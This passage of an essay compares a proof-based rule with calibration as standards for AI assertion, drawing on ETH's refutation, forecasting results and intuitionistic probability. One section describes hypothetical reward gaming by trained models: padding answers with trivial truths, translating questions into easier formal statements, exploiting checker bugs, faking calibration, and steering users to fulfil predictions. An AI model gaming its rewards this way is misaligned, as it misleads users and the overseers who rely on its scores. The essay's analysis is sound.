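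If the claims are not independent, the probability that all 100 are true could be anything from 0 to 99 percent, even when each claim's confidence figure is well calibrated. It is 0 in a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, where the claims are "ticket 1 lost", "ticket 2 lost" and so on, because one of them must be false. It is 99 percent if all the claims come from one database that is either entirely right or entirely wrong. A user who wants to rely on the whole report therefore needs a confidence figure for the whole report, which cannot be calculated from the separate figures alone.

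Combining proofs loses no certainty, unlike combining claims that are each only probable. By the BHK clause for "and", a proof of 100 claims is the 100 proofs together. This makes very long arguments possible. If each of the 17 million lines in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 4 in 100 million.

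On the weak view of assertion, people can sometimes state the whole even when its probability is low. Mandelkern and Dorst imagine that 98 guests have accepted invitations to a gala and each is 99 percent likely to come. The chance that all 98 come is again about 37 percent, but "Ninety-eight" is a fine answer to "How many guests will there be?" It is the most useful single number to give a caterer. It would be a bad answer if one absence invalidated a contract, as one false premise can invalidate a legal or medical argument.

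### The preface paradox

In 1965 D. C. Makinson described an author who believes every statement in their book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. The author seems reasonable, yet the statements and the admission cannot all be true. If the book makes 500 independent claims and each is 99 percent likely to be true, the probability of at least one mistake is over 99 percent. If the author may assert anything that is at least 99 percent likely, they may assert all 500 claims and also that at least one of them is false.

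Under the proof rule, a mathematician who has proved 500 theorems may assert them, separately and together, but may not say that one of them is wrong, since nobody has found an error. This seems to avoid the paradox. But mathematicians make mistakes, and an author whose ten previous books all contained errors has excellent evidence that the eleventh does too. Under the proof rule, the author cannot use this evidence to withdraw any theorem, because it does not identify the faulty one.

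Proof checkers greatly reduce the risk of an invalid step, but not the risk of a false premise or a faulty translation. If 100 checked proofs each depend on a separate translation, and each translation has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, there is a 37 percent chance that all 100 proofs establish what they appear to establish. Faulty translation explains EG-VAR's valid proofs of misread questions and the roughly 13 percent of OpenAI's October theorems whose Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. A reader who picked ten of the October theorems with Lean code at random and assumed each main theorem had been checked would be right about all ten about 25 percent of the time.

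A fault in a shared component is a single risk. If the same kernel checks all 100 proofs, using more proofs does not multiply that risk, and people can reduce it for every proof at once by running other checkers. Translations usually have to be checked one by one. So a system that follows the proof rule still needs something like the author's preface. It should state the rate at which the system's premises and translations fail, which can only be estimated from a record of past errors.

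### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which most experts had believed without proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". If there are *n* variables, an algorithm can always try all 2^*n* assignments. ETH says that there is a constant *c* greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time 2^(*cn*).

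The computer scientist Bill Gasarch called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) "widely believed" in a draft from about 2024, published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Gasarch based this on personal opinion and on many people's failure to find a faster algorithm, and regretted having nothing stronger. Opinion was more divided about a bolder version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). In the talk *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams took the view that SETH was false and called this the minority opinion. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that researchers could not be completely confident of SETH but were unlikely to disprove it soon.

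OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026 and also published a Lean proof. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm runs in time 2 raised to a power of order *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), apart from a much smaller factor. As *n* grows, this power becomes smaller than *cn* for any fixed *c* > 0, so ETH is false, and so is SETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which a Claude model discovered, and it also has a Lean version. Other researchers quickly posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026) reported another within a month in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

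In September 2026, a system under the proof rule would have had to answer "Undetermined" when asked whether ETH was true. It could have added that no published algorithm contradicted ETH. It could also have asserted proven conditionals, such as that if ETH holds, the obvious way of finding *k* points in a network that are all linked to each other is essentially the best possible. That conditional is still correct, but because ETH is false, nothing about the network problem follows from it. Fortnow notes that the consequences of ETH may be true even though ETH is not, so they are open again. A system that had asserted them without the "if" would have had to withdraw them.

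A calibrated system could have said much more in September, such as that ETH was 90 percent likely to be true. The refutation is consistent with good calibration, since one in ten such claims should be false. The forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.81, worse than the 0.36 for a forecast of 60 percent, but a single case cannot show which system is better in general. The danger was in stating as fact any claim whose probability passed a threshold. With a threshold of 75 percent, a system that was 90 percent confident would have told users that 3-SAT requires exponential time, and it would have been wrong.

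Gasarch's list of favourite hardness assumptions offers a slightly larger sample. AI systems settled four of them, proving the unique games conjecture and refuting ETH and two assumptions about the running times of simpler problems. If all four had deserved 90 percent confidence and were independent, the chance of at most one being true would have been less than 0.4 percent. This suggests many people were overconfident. However, the sample includes only settled assumptions, and false ones are easier to settle. As Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), showing that a faster method exists takes just one algorithm, whereas proving that none exists requires ruling out infinitely many. A calibration score that counts only settled conjectures will therefore make believers in hardness look worse calibrated than they are.

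The right probability is also hard to determine. The same post reports that Williams put the chance that P = NP at 20 percent, which Fortnow considered nearly 20 points too high. The problem is still open, so their disagreement is unresolved. A calibration standard allows both figures until there is enough of a record to choose between them.

Withholding every unproved claim also has drawbacks. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) argues that a science can be too sceptical, and that discarding all evidence short of proof will not help researchers learn the truth about computation any faster. The proof rule leaves most hard questions unanswered. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow reports that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 percent of the open problems it worked on for the October release. A calibrated system could have given a probability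 for its answer to each of the others.

But belief in an unproved claim can discourage people from testing it. OpenAI's model refuted the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports the view of Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, that belief in the conjecture had probably hindered mathematicians' progress. An AI system that told millions of students "ETH is true" could have a similar effect. If it said "ETH is 90 percent likely" instead, the students would at least know that a refutation might exist.

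Even a proved claim needs careful wording. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, so a system that quotes the paper's exact bound as machine-checked claims more than the proof covers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result for the weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the version of the algorithm that attains the paper's bound only does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input larger than that. "ETH is false" meets both standards, but a programmer would be wrong to conclude from it that 3-SAT has become easier in practice.

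### Forecasts

Nobody can have a witness today for a claim about next month's election, so under the proof rule the claim is Undetermined until the event, however much evidence there is. The rule still allows statements about the present record, such as the latest polling average. If waiting and looking counts as a decision method, the rule also allows "this candidate will win or will not", which is uninformative. A calibrated system can give a probability immediately, and others can score it after the votes are counted.

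AI systems have become good at forecasting. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
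|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better (*p* = 0.935), and the improvement since spring could also easily be due to chance. Professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The choice of bots mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

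Results elsewhere are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July, AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the ForecastBench test. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and machines. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September.

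These results do not measure calibration alone, since a team can also score well by knowing more. But they do show that the proof rule would withhold useful forecasts. A city deciding whether to prepare for a flood needs the best available probability, and a system that answered "Undetermined" would deny it a forecast that may be as good as any professional's. The proof rule has an advantage only when somebody needs to contest a particular claim. A forecast of 70 percent is compatible with either outcome, so a person harmed because of one forecast cannot use the outcome to show that the figure was wrong. They can challenge only the reasoning behind it, if the system gave any, or the system's general record.

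### What each standard rewards in training

A model trained with rewards may learn to earn them in ways its developers did not intend. Suppose they reward a model for each claim that comes with an accepted certificate and penalise claims without one. This encourages the model to look for proofs, but also to prefer claims that are easy to prove. It can fill an answer with trivial truths, or translate a hard question into an easier formal statement whose proof the checker will accept. It can also look for a bug in the checker, or for a source that the rules accept but should not. If the developers only penalise uncertified claims, without rewarding certified ones, a model that always answers "Undetermined" gets a perfect score.

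Calibration is easy to game if it is the only thing developers measure. Suppose a model makes 100 doubtful claims, of which 50 are right, and assigns each one 90 percent confidence. If it adds 400 claims that are certainly true and assigns those 90 percent as well, 450 of the 500 claims are right, and the model is perfectly calibrated at 90 percent. A user who relies on one of the doubtful claims still has a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

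A proper scoring rule penalizes this trick. The average Brier score for the 500 claims is 0.09, whereas honest labels of 50 and 100 percent would have scored a better 0.05. But a proper rule doesn't help if the model chooses its own questions, since it can get a perfect score by being certain that 2 + 2 = 4. The rule also doesn't work as intended if the model can influence the outcome. A model that predicts whether a user will finish a course could improve its score by discouraging the user. If nobody can verify a claim, the score depends on what a grader believes, and the model learns to predict the grader's beliefs.

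Contests can also distort the incentive to report honest probabilities. A forecaster who cares only about finishing first may do better by exaggerating, because a few lucky extreme forecasts can win, while honest forecasts would leave them in the middle.

Both standards reward vagueness, since "somewhere in Canada" is easier to prove than "in Halifax" and deserves more confidence. Developers can counter this by fixing the questions and the required level of detail in advance and giving credit for informative answers, as the weak view of assertion would suggest. Under the proof rule, somebody other than the model also has to fix or check the formal statements. If a model cheats, a certificate is easier to investigate than a confidence figure, because a reader can compare its formal statement with the user's question. A reader cannot tell from a single claim whether the confidence figure is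 honest, and an auditor needs many scored claims to find out.

### Verdicts case by case

The table assumes that the calibrated system asserts or denies a claim without stating a confidence level when its confidence reaches 95 percent. The system's confidence in ETH in September 2026 is also assumed.

| Claim | Proof rule | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 91 is composite | Assert | Assert |
| Miriam's ticket lost (drawn but not announced) | Undetermined | Assert, at 99.95% |
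| Every ticket lost | Deny, from the rules of the lottery | Deny |
| John will bring Indian food | Undetermined | Report 55% |
| One claim at 99%, with no certificate | Undetermined | Assert |
| 100 such claims together, if independent | Undetermined | Report 37% |
| 100 claims together, each with a checked proof | Assert | Assert only if the premises and translations are reliable enough |
| ETH, in September 2026 | Undetermined | Report 90% |
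| If ETH holds, the network search has no essentially faster method | Assert | Assert |
| ETH, since October 2026 | Deny | Deny |
| A candidate will win next month, on evidence that supports 70% | Undetermined until the result | Report 70% |

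## Can one theory combine witnesses and probabilities?

Under the proof rule, the only answer to an open question is "Undetermined", while a calibrated system can state a probability that nobody can check. Several theories are meant to avoid both problems. Some change the laws of probability so that a claim gains probability only from situations in which something establishes it. Others keep the ordinary laws and are meant to provide grounds for the probability itself.

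### Probability without excluded middle

Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, wrote the laws of probability in a form that works for any logic with "and" and "or". A function P that gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1 is a probability function for a logic if it meets four conditions:

- **P0.** P(A) = 0 if A is a contradiction in that logic.
- **P1.** P(A) = 1 if A is a theorem of that logic.
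- **P2.** If B follows from A in that logic, P(A) is no greater than P(B).
- **P3.** P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

With classical logic, these conditions give ordinary probability theory. With constructive logic, they give intuitionistic probability, which treats negation differently:

1. By P3, P(p) + P(not p) = P(p or not p) + P(p and not p).
2. By P0, the last term is 0.
3. Therefore P(not p) = P(p or not p) − P(p).

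In classical logic, "p or not p" is a theorem, so P1 gives it probability 1 and line 3 becomes the usual rule P(not p) = 1 − P(p). In constructive logic, "p or not p" is not a theorem, so its probability can be less than 1.

For example, suppose that in the three-state fork used earlier for growing information, the open root has a weight of 0.4, the branch where somebody has established p has 0.35, and the branch where p is refuted has 0.25. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the states where it holds.

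| Statement | Where it holds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| p | yes-branch | 0.35 |
| not p | no-branch | 0.25 |
| p or not p | both branches | 0.60 |
| not not p | yes-branch | 0.35 |
| not not (p or not p) | everywhere | 1 |

Here P(p) is 0.35 and P(not p) is 0.25, so P(not p) is less than 1 − P(p), which is 0.65. We can read the difference of 0.4 as the chance that inquiry ends without settling the question. If we learn that somebody has settled it, but not which way, we divide both probabilities by their sum, 0.6. P(p) then rises to about 0.58 and P(not p) to about 0.42, and the two add up to 1.

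Weatherson was responding to the complaint that classical probability cannot represent complete ignorance. Under the classical rules, someone who has watched many coin tosses, half of them heads, and someone with no evidence must both give p and "not p" probabilities that add up to 1. In the intuitionistic theory, the person with no evidence can put all the weight on the root, which gives both p and "not p" a probability of 0.

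*Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras* (2016) notes that logicians have not agreed on what an intuitionistic probability function should be, but treats Weatherson's conditions as necessary. *Paracomplete Probabilities* (2025) applies the same approach to another logic without excluded middle.

### Bets that pay only on discovery

A common way to measure people's degrees of belief is to ask what they would pay for a bet that returns $1 if they are right. Gilbert Harman pointed out in 1983 that a real bet pays only when somebody finds out the answer. A person who holds bets on both p and "not p" may never collect anything, so they could reasonably pay less than $1 for the pair. Weatherson adds market interest to the winnings, so that a long wait does not explain the lower price.

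Weatherson argues for the four conditions by comparing sets of bets. Suppose someone values the bets on p and "not p" at 35 and 25 cents, but values a bet on "p or not p" at $1. An opponent sells this person the "or" bet for $1 and buys the other two from them for 60 cents. If the question is never settled, no bet pays. If it is settled either way, the person collects $1 on the "or" bet and owes $1 on one of the others. In both cases, the person loses 40 cents. Valuing the "or" bet at 60 cents removes the loss. Weatherson proves that a person avoids all such inconsistent valuations if and only if their degrees of belief meet the four conditions for constructive logic.

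The proof assumes that people value a set of bets at the sum of its members' values, which Weatherson admits is "economically suspect". It also assumes that a bet on "A or B" pays only when a bet on A or a bet on B pays. The second assumption does not fit the case of Hardy, who heard Nelson say "Kismet" or "Kiss me" but could not tell which. If his testimony settles the "or" bet and nobody can ever settle a bet on either phrase alone, reasonable prices are $1 for the "or" bet and nothing for each of the other two, which violates P3.

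Using such prices to measure belief has a more basic problem. A botanist might be 90 percent confident that there were strawberries in Cozzo's Alpine wood in June 1896, but pay only a cent for a bet that requires somebody to prove it, because anyone is unlikely to find out. A classical bettor would offer the same price, because "somebody will establish p", "somebody will refute p" and "neither will happen" are three exclusive outcomes whose ordinary probabilities add to 1. The betting argument therefore supports intuitionistic probability as an account of what people will discover, but it supports it as an account of what is true only for someone who already ties truth to discovery. Harman himself thought it would be a mistake to adopt intuitionistic logic for this reason.

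### A mole and a brain in a vat

In *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Jehle and Weatherson used the theory to defend dogmatism, a view of perception. Dogmatists hold that seeing what looks like a mole on your thigh can justify believing that you have a mole, even if you have no prior reason to trust your eyesight. If the mole is real, you are not being deceived by a fake one, so the same experience should also justify ruling out a fake.

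Classical probability seems to forbid this. Suppose that before you look, there is a 10 percent chance that you will seem to see a mole, including a 1 percent chance that you will seem to see one because somebody has glued on a fake. Once you seem to see a mole, the probability that you are seeing a fake rises from 1 to 10 percent, so the probability that you are not seeing a fake falls from 99 to 90 percent. Evidence can hardly justify believing a claim if it makes that claim less probable.

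In intuitionistic probability, new evidence can raise the probabilities of both a statement and its negation. Smith illustrates this in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism* with a fork of three states, a root and two branches, each with a weight of 1/3. The mole appears on both branches but not at the root, and the appearance is deceptive on only one branch. "There is a deceptive appearance" and its negation each start at 1/3. Learning that the mole appears removes the root, and both rise to 1/2 because the root's weight, which Smith calls a "reservoir of unclaimed mass," is split between the branches.

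Jehle and Weatherson add that a person can use this defence without accepting constructive logic. Someone who is 95 percent sure that classical logic is correct can average a classical and an intuitionistic probability function, giving the classical one a weight of 0.95. The average can meet the intuitionistic conditions without meeting the classical ones, and some such averages let the appearance count against deception.

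Smith replies that the defence requires doubts about particular statements, not just about a general law. Someone who questions whether "Either I'm wearing socks or I'm not" is true purely because of its form still has no reason to doubt that it is true. But Smith proves that the dogmatist must give a probability below 1 to "It appears to me that I have a mole or it does not", which anyone can settle by looking.

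This objection is convincing, and a constructivist can accept it, because constructive logic keeps excluded middle for questions we have a method of deciding. The unclaimed weight for those questions should be zero. An AI system that used intuitionistic probabilities could reserve some weight for "nobody will settle this" on an open conjecture, but not on whether a file contains a certain word.

### Questions with no definite answer

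Some questions may stay open because they have no definite answer, such as whether a moderately wealthy person is rich. Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, proposes that our degree of belief in a claim should be the probability that it is determinately true. Suppose there is a 35 percent chance that Sam is definitely rich, 25 percent that he is definitely not, and 40 percent that he is a borderline case. Our degrees of belief in "Sam is rich" and "Sam is not rich" are then 0.35 and 0.25, as in the fork. But Field keeps classical logic, so "Sam is rich or he is not" is determinately true and our degree of belief in it is 1. This gives up the rule that the degrees of belief in two exclusive claims add up to the degree of belief that one or the other is true.

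Field applies this to only some of the questions that nobody can answer. Events deep inside a black hole may be definite even if we can't discover them, and our degrees of belief about them should add up to 1 as usual. In mathematics, Field thinks that the number of real numbers may be indeterminate, because the usual axioms of set theory allow many different answers. A mathematician who agrees will see no point in gathering evidence for one answer, while one who thinks there is a definite answer may keep looking. The numbers in Field's theory therefore measure something different from a lack of proof. An AI system that gave low probabilities to both sides of a question would have to explain whether it meant that the question has no definite answer or that neither side has been proved.

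### Belief as the probability of a proof

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another theory that allows low belief in both p and "not p". *The dynamics of belief* (2022) gives the example of a completely reliable source that tells us a car has a single colour, but not which one. We should fully believe "the car is blue or it is not", but we have no evidence for either half. A belief function can therefore assign a belief of 1 to the whole statement and 0 to each half.

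Judea Pearl proposed in 1988 that a belief function gives the probability that a claim is provable, not that it is true. Suppose a witness says the car is blue, and there is an 80 percent chance that the witness is reliable. The evidence then proves "blue" with probability 0.8 and "not blue" with probability 0, because testimony from an unreliable witness is not evidence for any colour. Per Olof Ekelöf made a similar suggestion for courts in 1982, which Smets describes in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*. On that view, judges should care more about the probability that the evidence worked as it should than about the probability of the charge.

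Belief functions and intuitionistic probabilities can therefore agree about p and "not p" but differ about excluded middle. This can happen when the evidence has a 35 percent chance of proving p, a 25 percent chance of refuting it and a 40 percent chance of doing neither.

| | p | not p | p or not p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitionistic probability | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Belief function | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1 |
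| One possible classical probability | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

The first two rows use different standards of proof. A classical reasoner can prove "p or not p" without any evidence. Under the BHK clause, proving it requires a proof of one side, and the chance of having one is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6. The classical row must divide the remaining 0.4 between p and not p, so the probability of p could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.75.

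Belief functions can represent Hardy's evidence, but it is less clear how they should change when new evidence arrives. Suppose the evidence proves only that a car is blue or green, and we then learn that it is not green. Dempster's rule raises belief in "blue" to 1, because the old and new evidence together prove it. The ordinary rule for conditional probability, applied to what the old evidence proved, gives no answer, because it divides by the probability that the old evidence had already proved "not green", which is 0. Smets accepts that Pearl's reading fits belief functions at a single moment, but thinks it still needs an account of this kind of updating.

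Low belief in both a claim and its negation also leaves out conflicting evidence. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) builds on earlier work that measures support for a claim, support against it, conflict and missing information separately. These measures could quantify the difference between Jülich's codes U-EVIDENCE and U-CONFLICT. Their logic also has an operator for claims that behave classically. Brouwer would have rejected their main example, an unsettled mathematical conjecture that they say we already know to be either true or false.

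### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1, even if nobody has proved it yet. A real reasoner needs to give some sentences a probability of, say, 70 percent, even though they may later turn out to be theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities over time. The sentences include conjectures such as the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2.

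*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method as a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If a sentence has a probability of 50 percent on a given day, traders can buy or sell its share for 50 cents that day. The prices must be set so that no trader can make unlimited profits while using a reasonably fast program and risking only a limited amount.

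This requirement forces the prices to reflect patterns that nobody has proved. Suppose the market kept charging 50 cents for shares in claims that a particular distant digit of pi is 7, but only about one in ten of these claims turned out to be true. A simple trader could keep selling the shares and make unlimited profits as computers worked out the digits. The market therefore has to lower its price for such claims before anyone has computed the next digit.

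The rules for valuing shares also build in excluded middle. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, explain that a market that paid out when somebody proved a sentence would measure provability. Logical induction instead values shares under every labelling of sentences as true or false that fits the meanings of the logical words and what has been proved so far. In each labelling, either p or "not p" is true, so one share of each is together worth exactly $1, even if p is never settled. If the pair cost 80 cents, a trader could buy it every day and count a gain of 20 cents each time, so the prices must approach a total of $1. In Harman's market, which pays only on discovery, the same pair could reasonably cost 60 cents.

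For an open conjecture, such as whether the digit 7 occurs infinitely often in pi, the algorithm gives a probability without a witness, and with no guarantee that today's probability is a good estimate. The requirement rules out unlimited profits over an infinite future. A trader can gain only a limited amount in the first thousand days, so replacing those days' prices with arbitrary ones would not violate it. A user can check that the algorithm produced a price of 90 percent, but this does not show that 90 percent is a good estimate.

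Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh add that logical induction does not use the relationship between "some number has the property" and claims about particular numbers. They propose a market in which traders buy the right to play a game. A trader who holds the claim that some *x* has a property must eventually offer a finite list of candidates, and one who holds a claim about every *x* must accept a finite list of challenges chosen by an opponent. The game continues until only claims that somebody can check remain.

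This market rewards people for finding witnesses. The claim that some number is at least as large as every number is false, but it looks true if we test only the numbers up to any fixed limit, because the limit itself is the largest. In the game, the holder has to name candidates first, and the opponent answers with a larger number. But the price is no longer simply the probability that a claim is true, because a trader who is certain a witness exists but has no idea how to find it may be unwilling to pay much to play.

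### Deriving and testing a probability

Type theory can also represent probabilities without changing them. D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, present a system called TPTND for reasoning about programs whose outputs vary by chance. In slightly simplified notation, it has statements such as:

```
toss_100 : Heads_expected_0.5
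toss_100 : Heads_observed_30/100
```

The first line states that we expect heads in half of 100 tosses, and the second that we observed 30 heads. In Martin-Löf's notation *a* : A, the part before the colon is a proof. Here it is a process, and the part after the colon is an output of that process.

The rules derive new probabilities from old ones. A fair die has a 1/6 chance of showing 1 and a 1/6 chance of showing 3, so it has a 1/3 chance of showing one or the other. The system multiplies the probabilities of two outputs only if the processes are independent. The chance that a process gives anything other than a particular output is 1 minus the chance that it gives that output. Constructivists can accept this rule for finished runs, because anyone can check, for example, whether a coin toss came up heads.

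Another rule compares the expected probability *a* with the observed frequency *f*. The process counts as trustworthy if they differ by no more than a tolerance ε(*n*), which depends on the number of runs *n* and which the user chooses for each application. With a tolerance of 0.1 for 100 tosses, the coin above fails, because 0.5 and 0.3 differ by 0.2. A coin with a 55 percent chance of heads would usually pass, but it would almost certainly fail after 10,000 tosses with a tolerance of 0.01.

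In *A Typed λ-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs*, Genco and Primiero (2023) build a similar test into a small programming language. The test uses only a program's outputs, so it also works for opaque programs such as most AI systems. They prove that if a program follows the intended distribution, confidence in it approaches certainty as the number of runs grows.

"Trustworthy" in these systems means that outputs occur with the intended frequencies, not that they are true. To test an AI system's accuracy, somebody has to grade its answers first and treat "right" and "wrong" as the outputs. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot answers 90 percent of questions about drug doses correctly, and an auditor finds that 166 of 200 randomly chosen answers, or 83 percent, are right. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the claim fails because the gap is 7 points.

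### Asserting the probability instead of the claim

These methods suggest a compromise: a system may assert a probability if it can show the grounds for that number. D'Asaro and colleagues give an example that meets this condition. A bag contains five coins. Two are fair, one lands heads 80 percent of the time, and two land heads 90 percent of the time. Somebody draws a coin without looking, tosses it three times and gets two heads. For each type of coin, we multiply its share of the bag by the probability of a sequence with two heads and one tail:

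- Fair coins: 0.4 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.05
- The 80 percent coin: 0.2 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.0256
- The 90 percent coins: 0.4 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.0324

The probability that the coin is fair is 0.05 divided by the total, 0.108, or about 46 percent. A system with these data has proved that this is the probability given the contents of the bag, the random draw and the three tosses, and anyone can repeat the calculation. It has not proved that the coin is fair or that it is not. The proof rule applies as usual to the system's assertion, which includes the uncertainty. This doesn't require giving up excluded middle or changing the laws of probability.

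The compromise also works for Miriam's lottery ticket, where the number of tickets provides the grounds for the figure of 99.95 percent.

A record of past performance proves less. The auditor's record proves that 166 of 200 answers were right, not that the chatbot will get 83 percent of future questions right. A standard statistical method gives a range of about 78 to 88 percent for the chatbot's accuracy on similar questions. If the sample was random, ranges calculated this way contain the true figure about 95 percent of the time. Conformal methods offer a comparable guarantee for sets of answers. In each case, the system can prove how the method performs under its assumptions, but somebody has to check separately that the assumptions hold.

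A record can also support several accuracy figures for the same answer. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions were about children and the chatbot got 20 of those right. For a question about a child's dose, it could correctly report that it was right on 83 percent of all the questions or on 50 percent of those about children. A parent needs the lower figure, although it rests on a smaller sample. If developers may choose the group after seeing the results, they can choose the one that makes the system look best. A deployment contract of the kind Jülich proposes could specify the groups in advance.

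The grounds may also stop holding when developers change the model. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a bank that retunes its credit-scoring model and retrains it on data from a local branch. They note that TPTND has limited means to express whether the new versions deserve the same trust as the original, and develop another system to compare them. After an update, a chatbot that reports last year's accuracy needs either a new test or an argument that the update did not affect its accuracy.

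To combine several claims, a system needs grounds for saying how they are related, and EG-VAR's grades do not provide those grounds. If a report makes 100 claims that are each 99 percent likely, the system may state the 37 percent chance calculated earlier that all of them are true only if it can show that the claims are independent.

For many open questions, no such grounds exist. In September 2026, nobody could have derived a 90 percent probability for the Exponential Time Hypothesis from a known set of possibilities, the way one can for the coins in the bag. A record of how often experts had been right about similar conjectures would have helped somewhat, but people could reasonably disagree about which conjectures were similar, and the settled ones were not a random sample. Under the compromise, a system could report 90 percent as its own estimate and describe how it arrived at that number,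 but could not present the number as settled.
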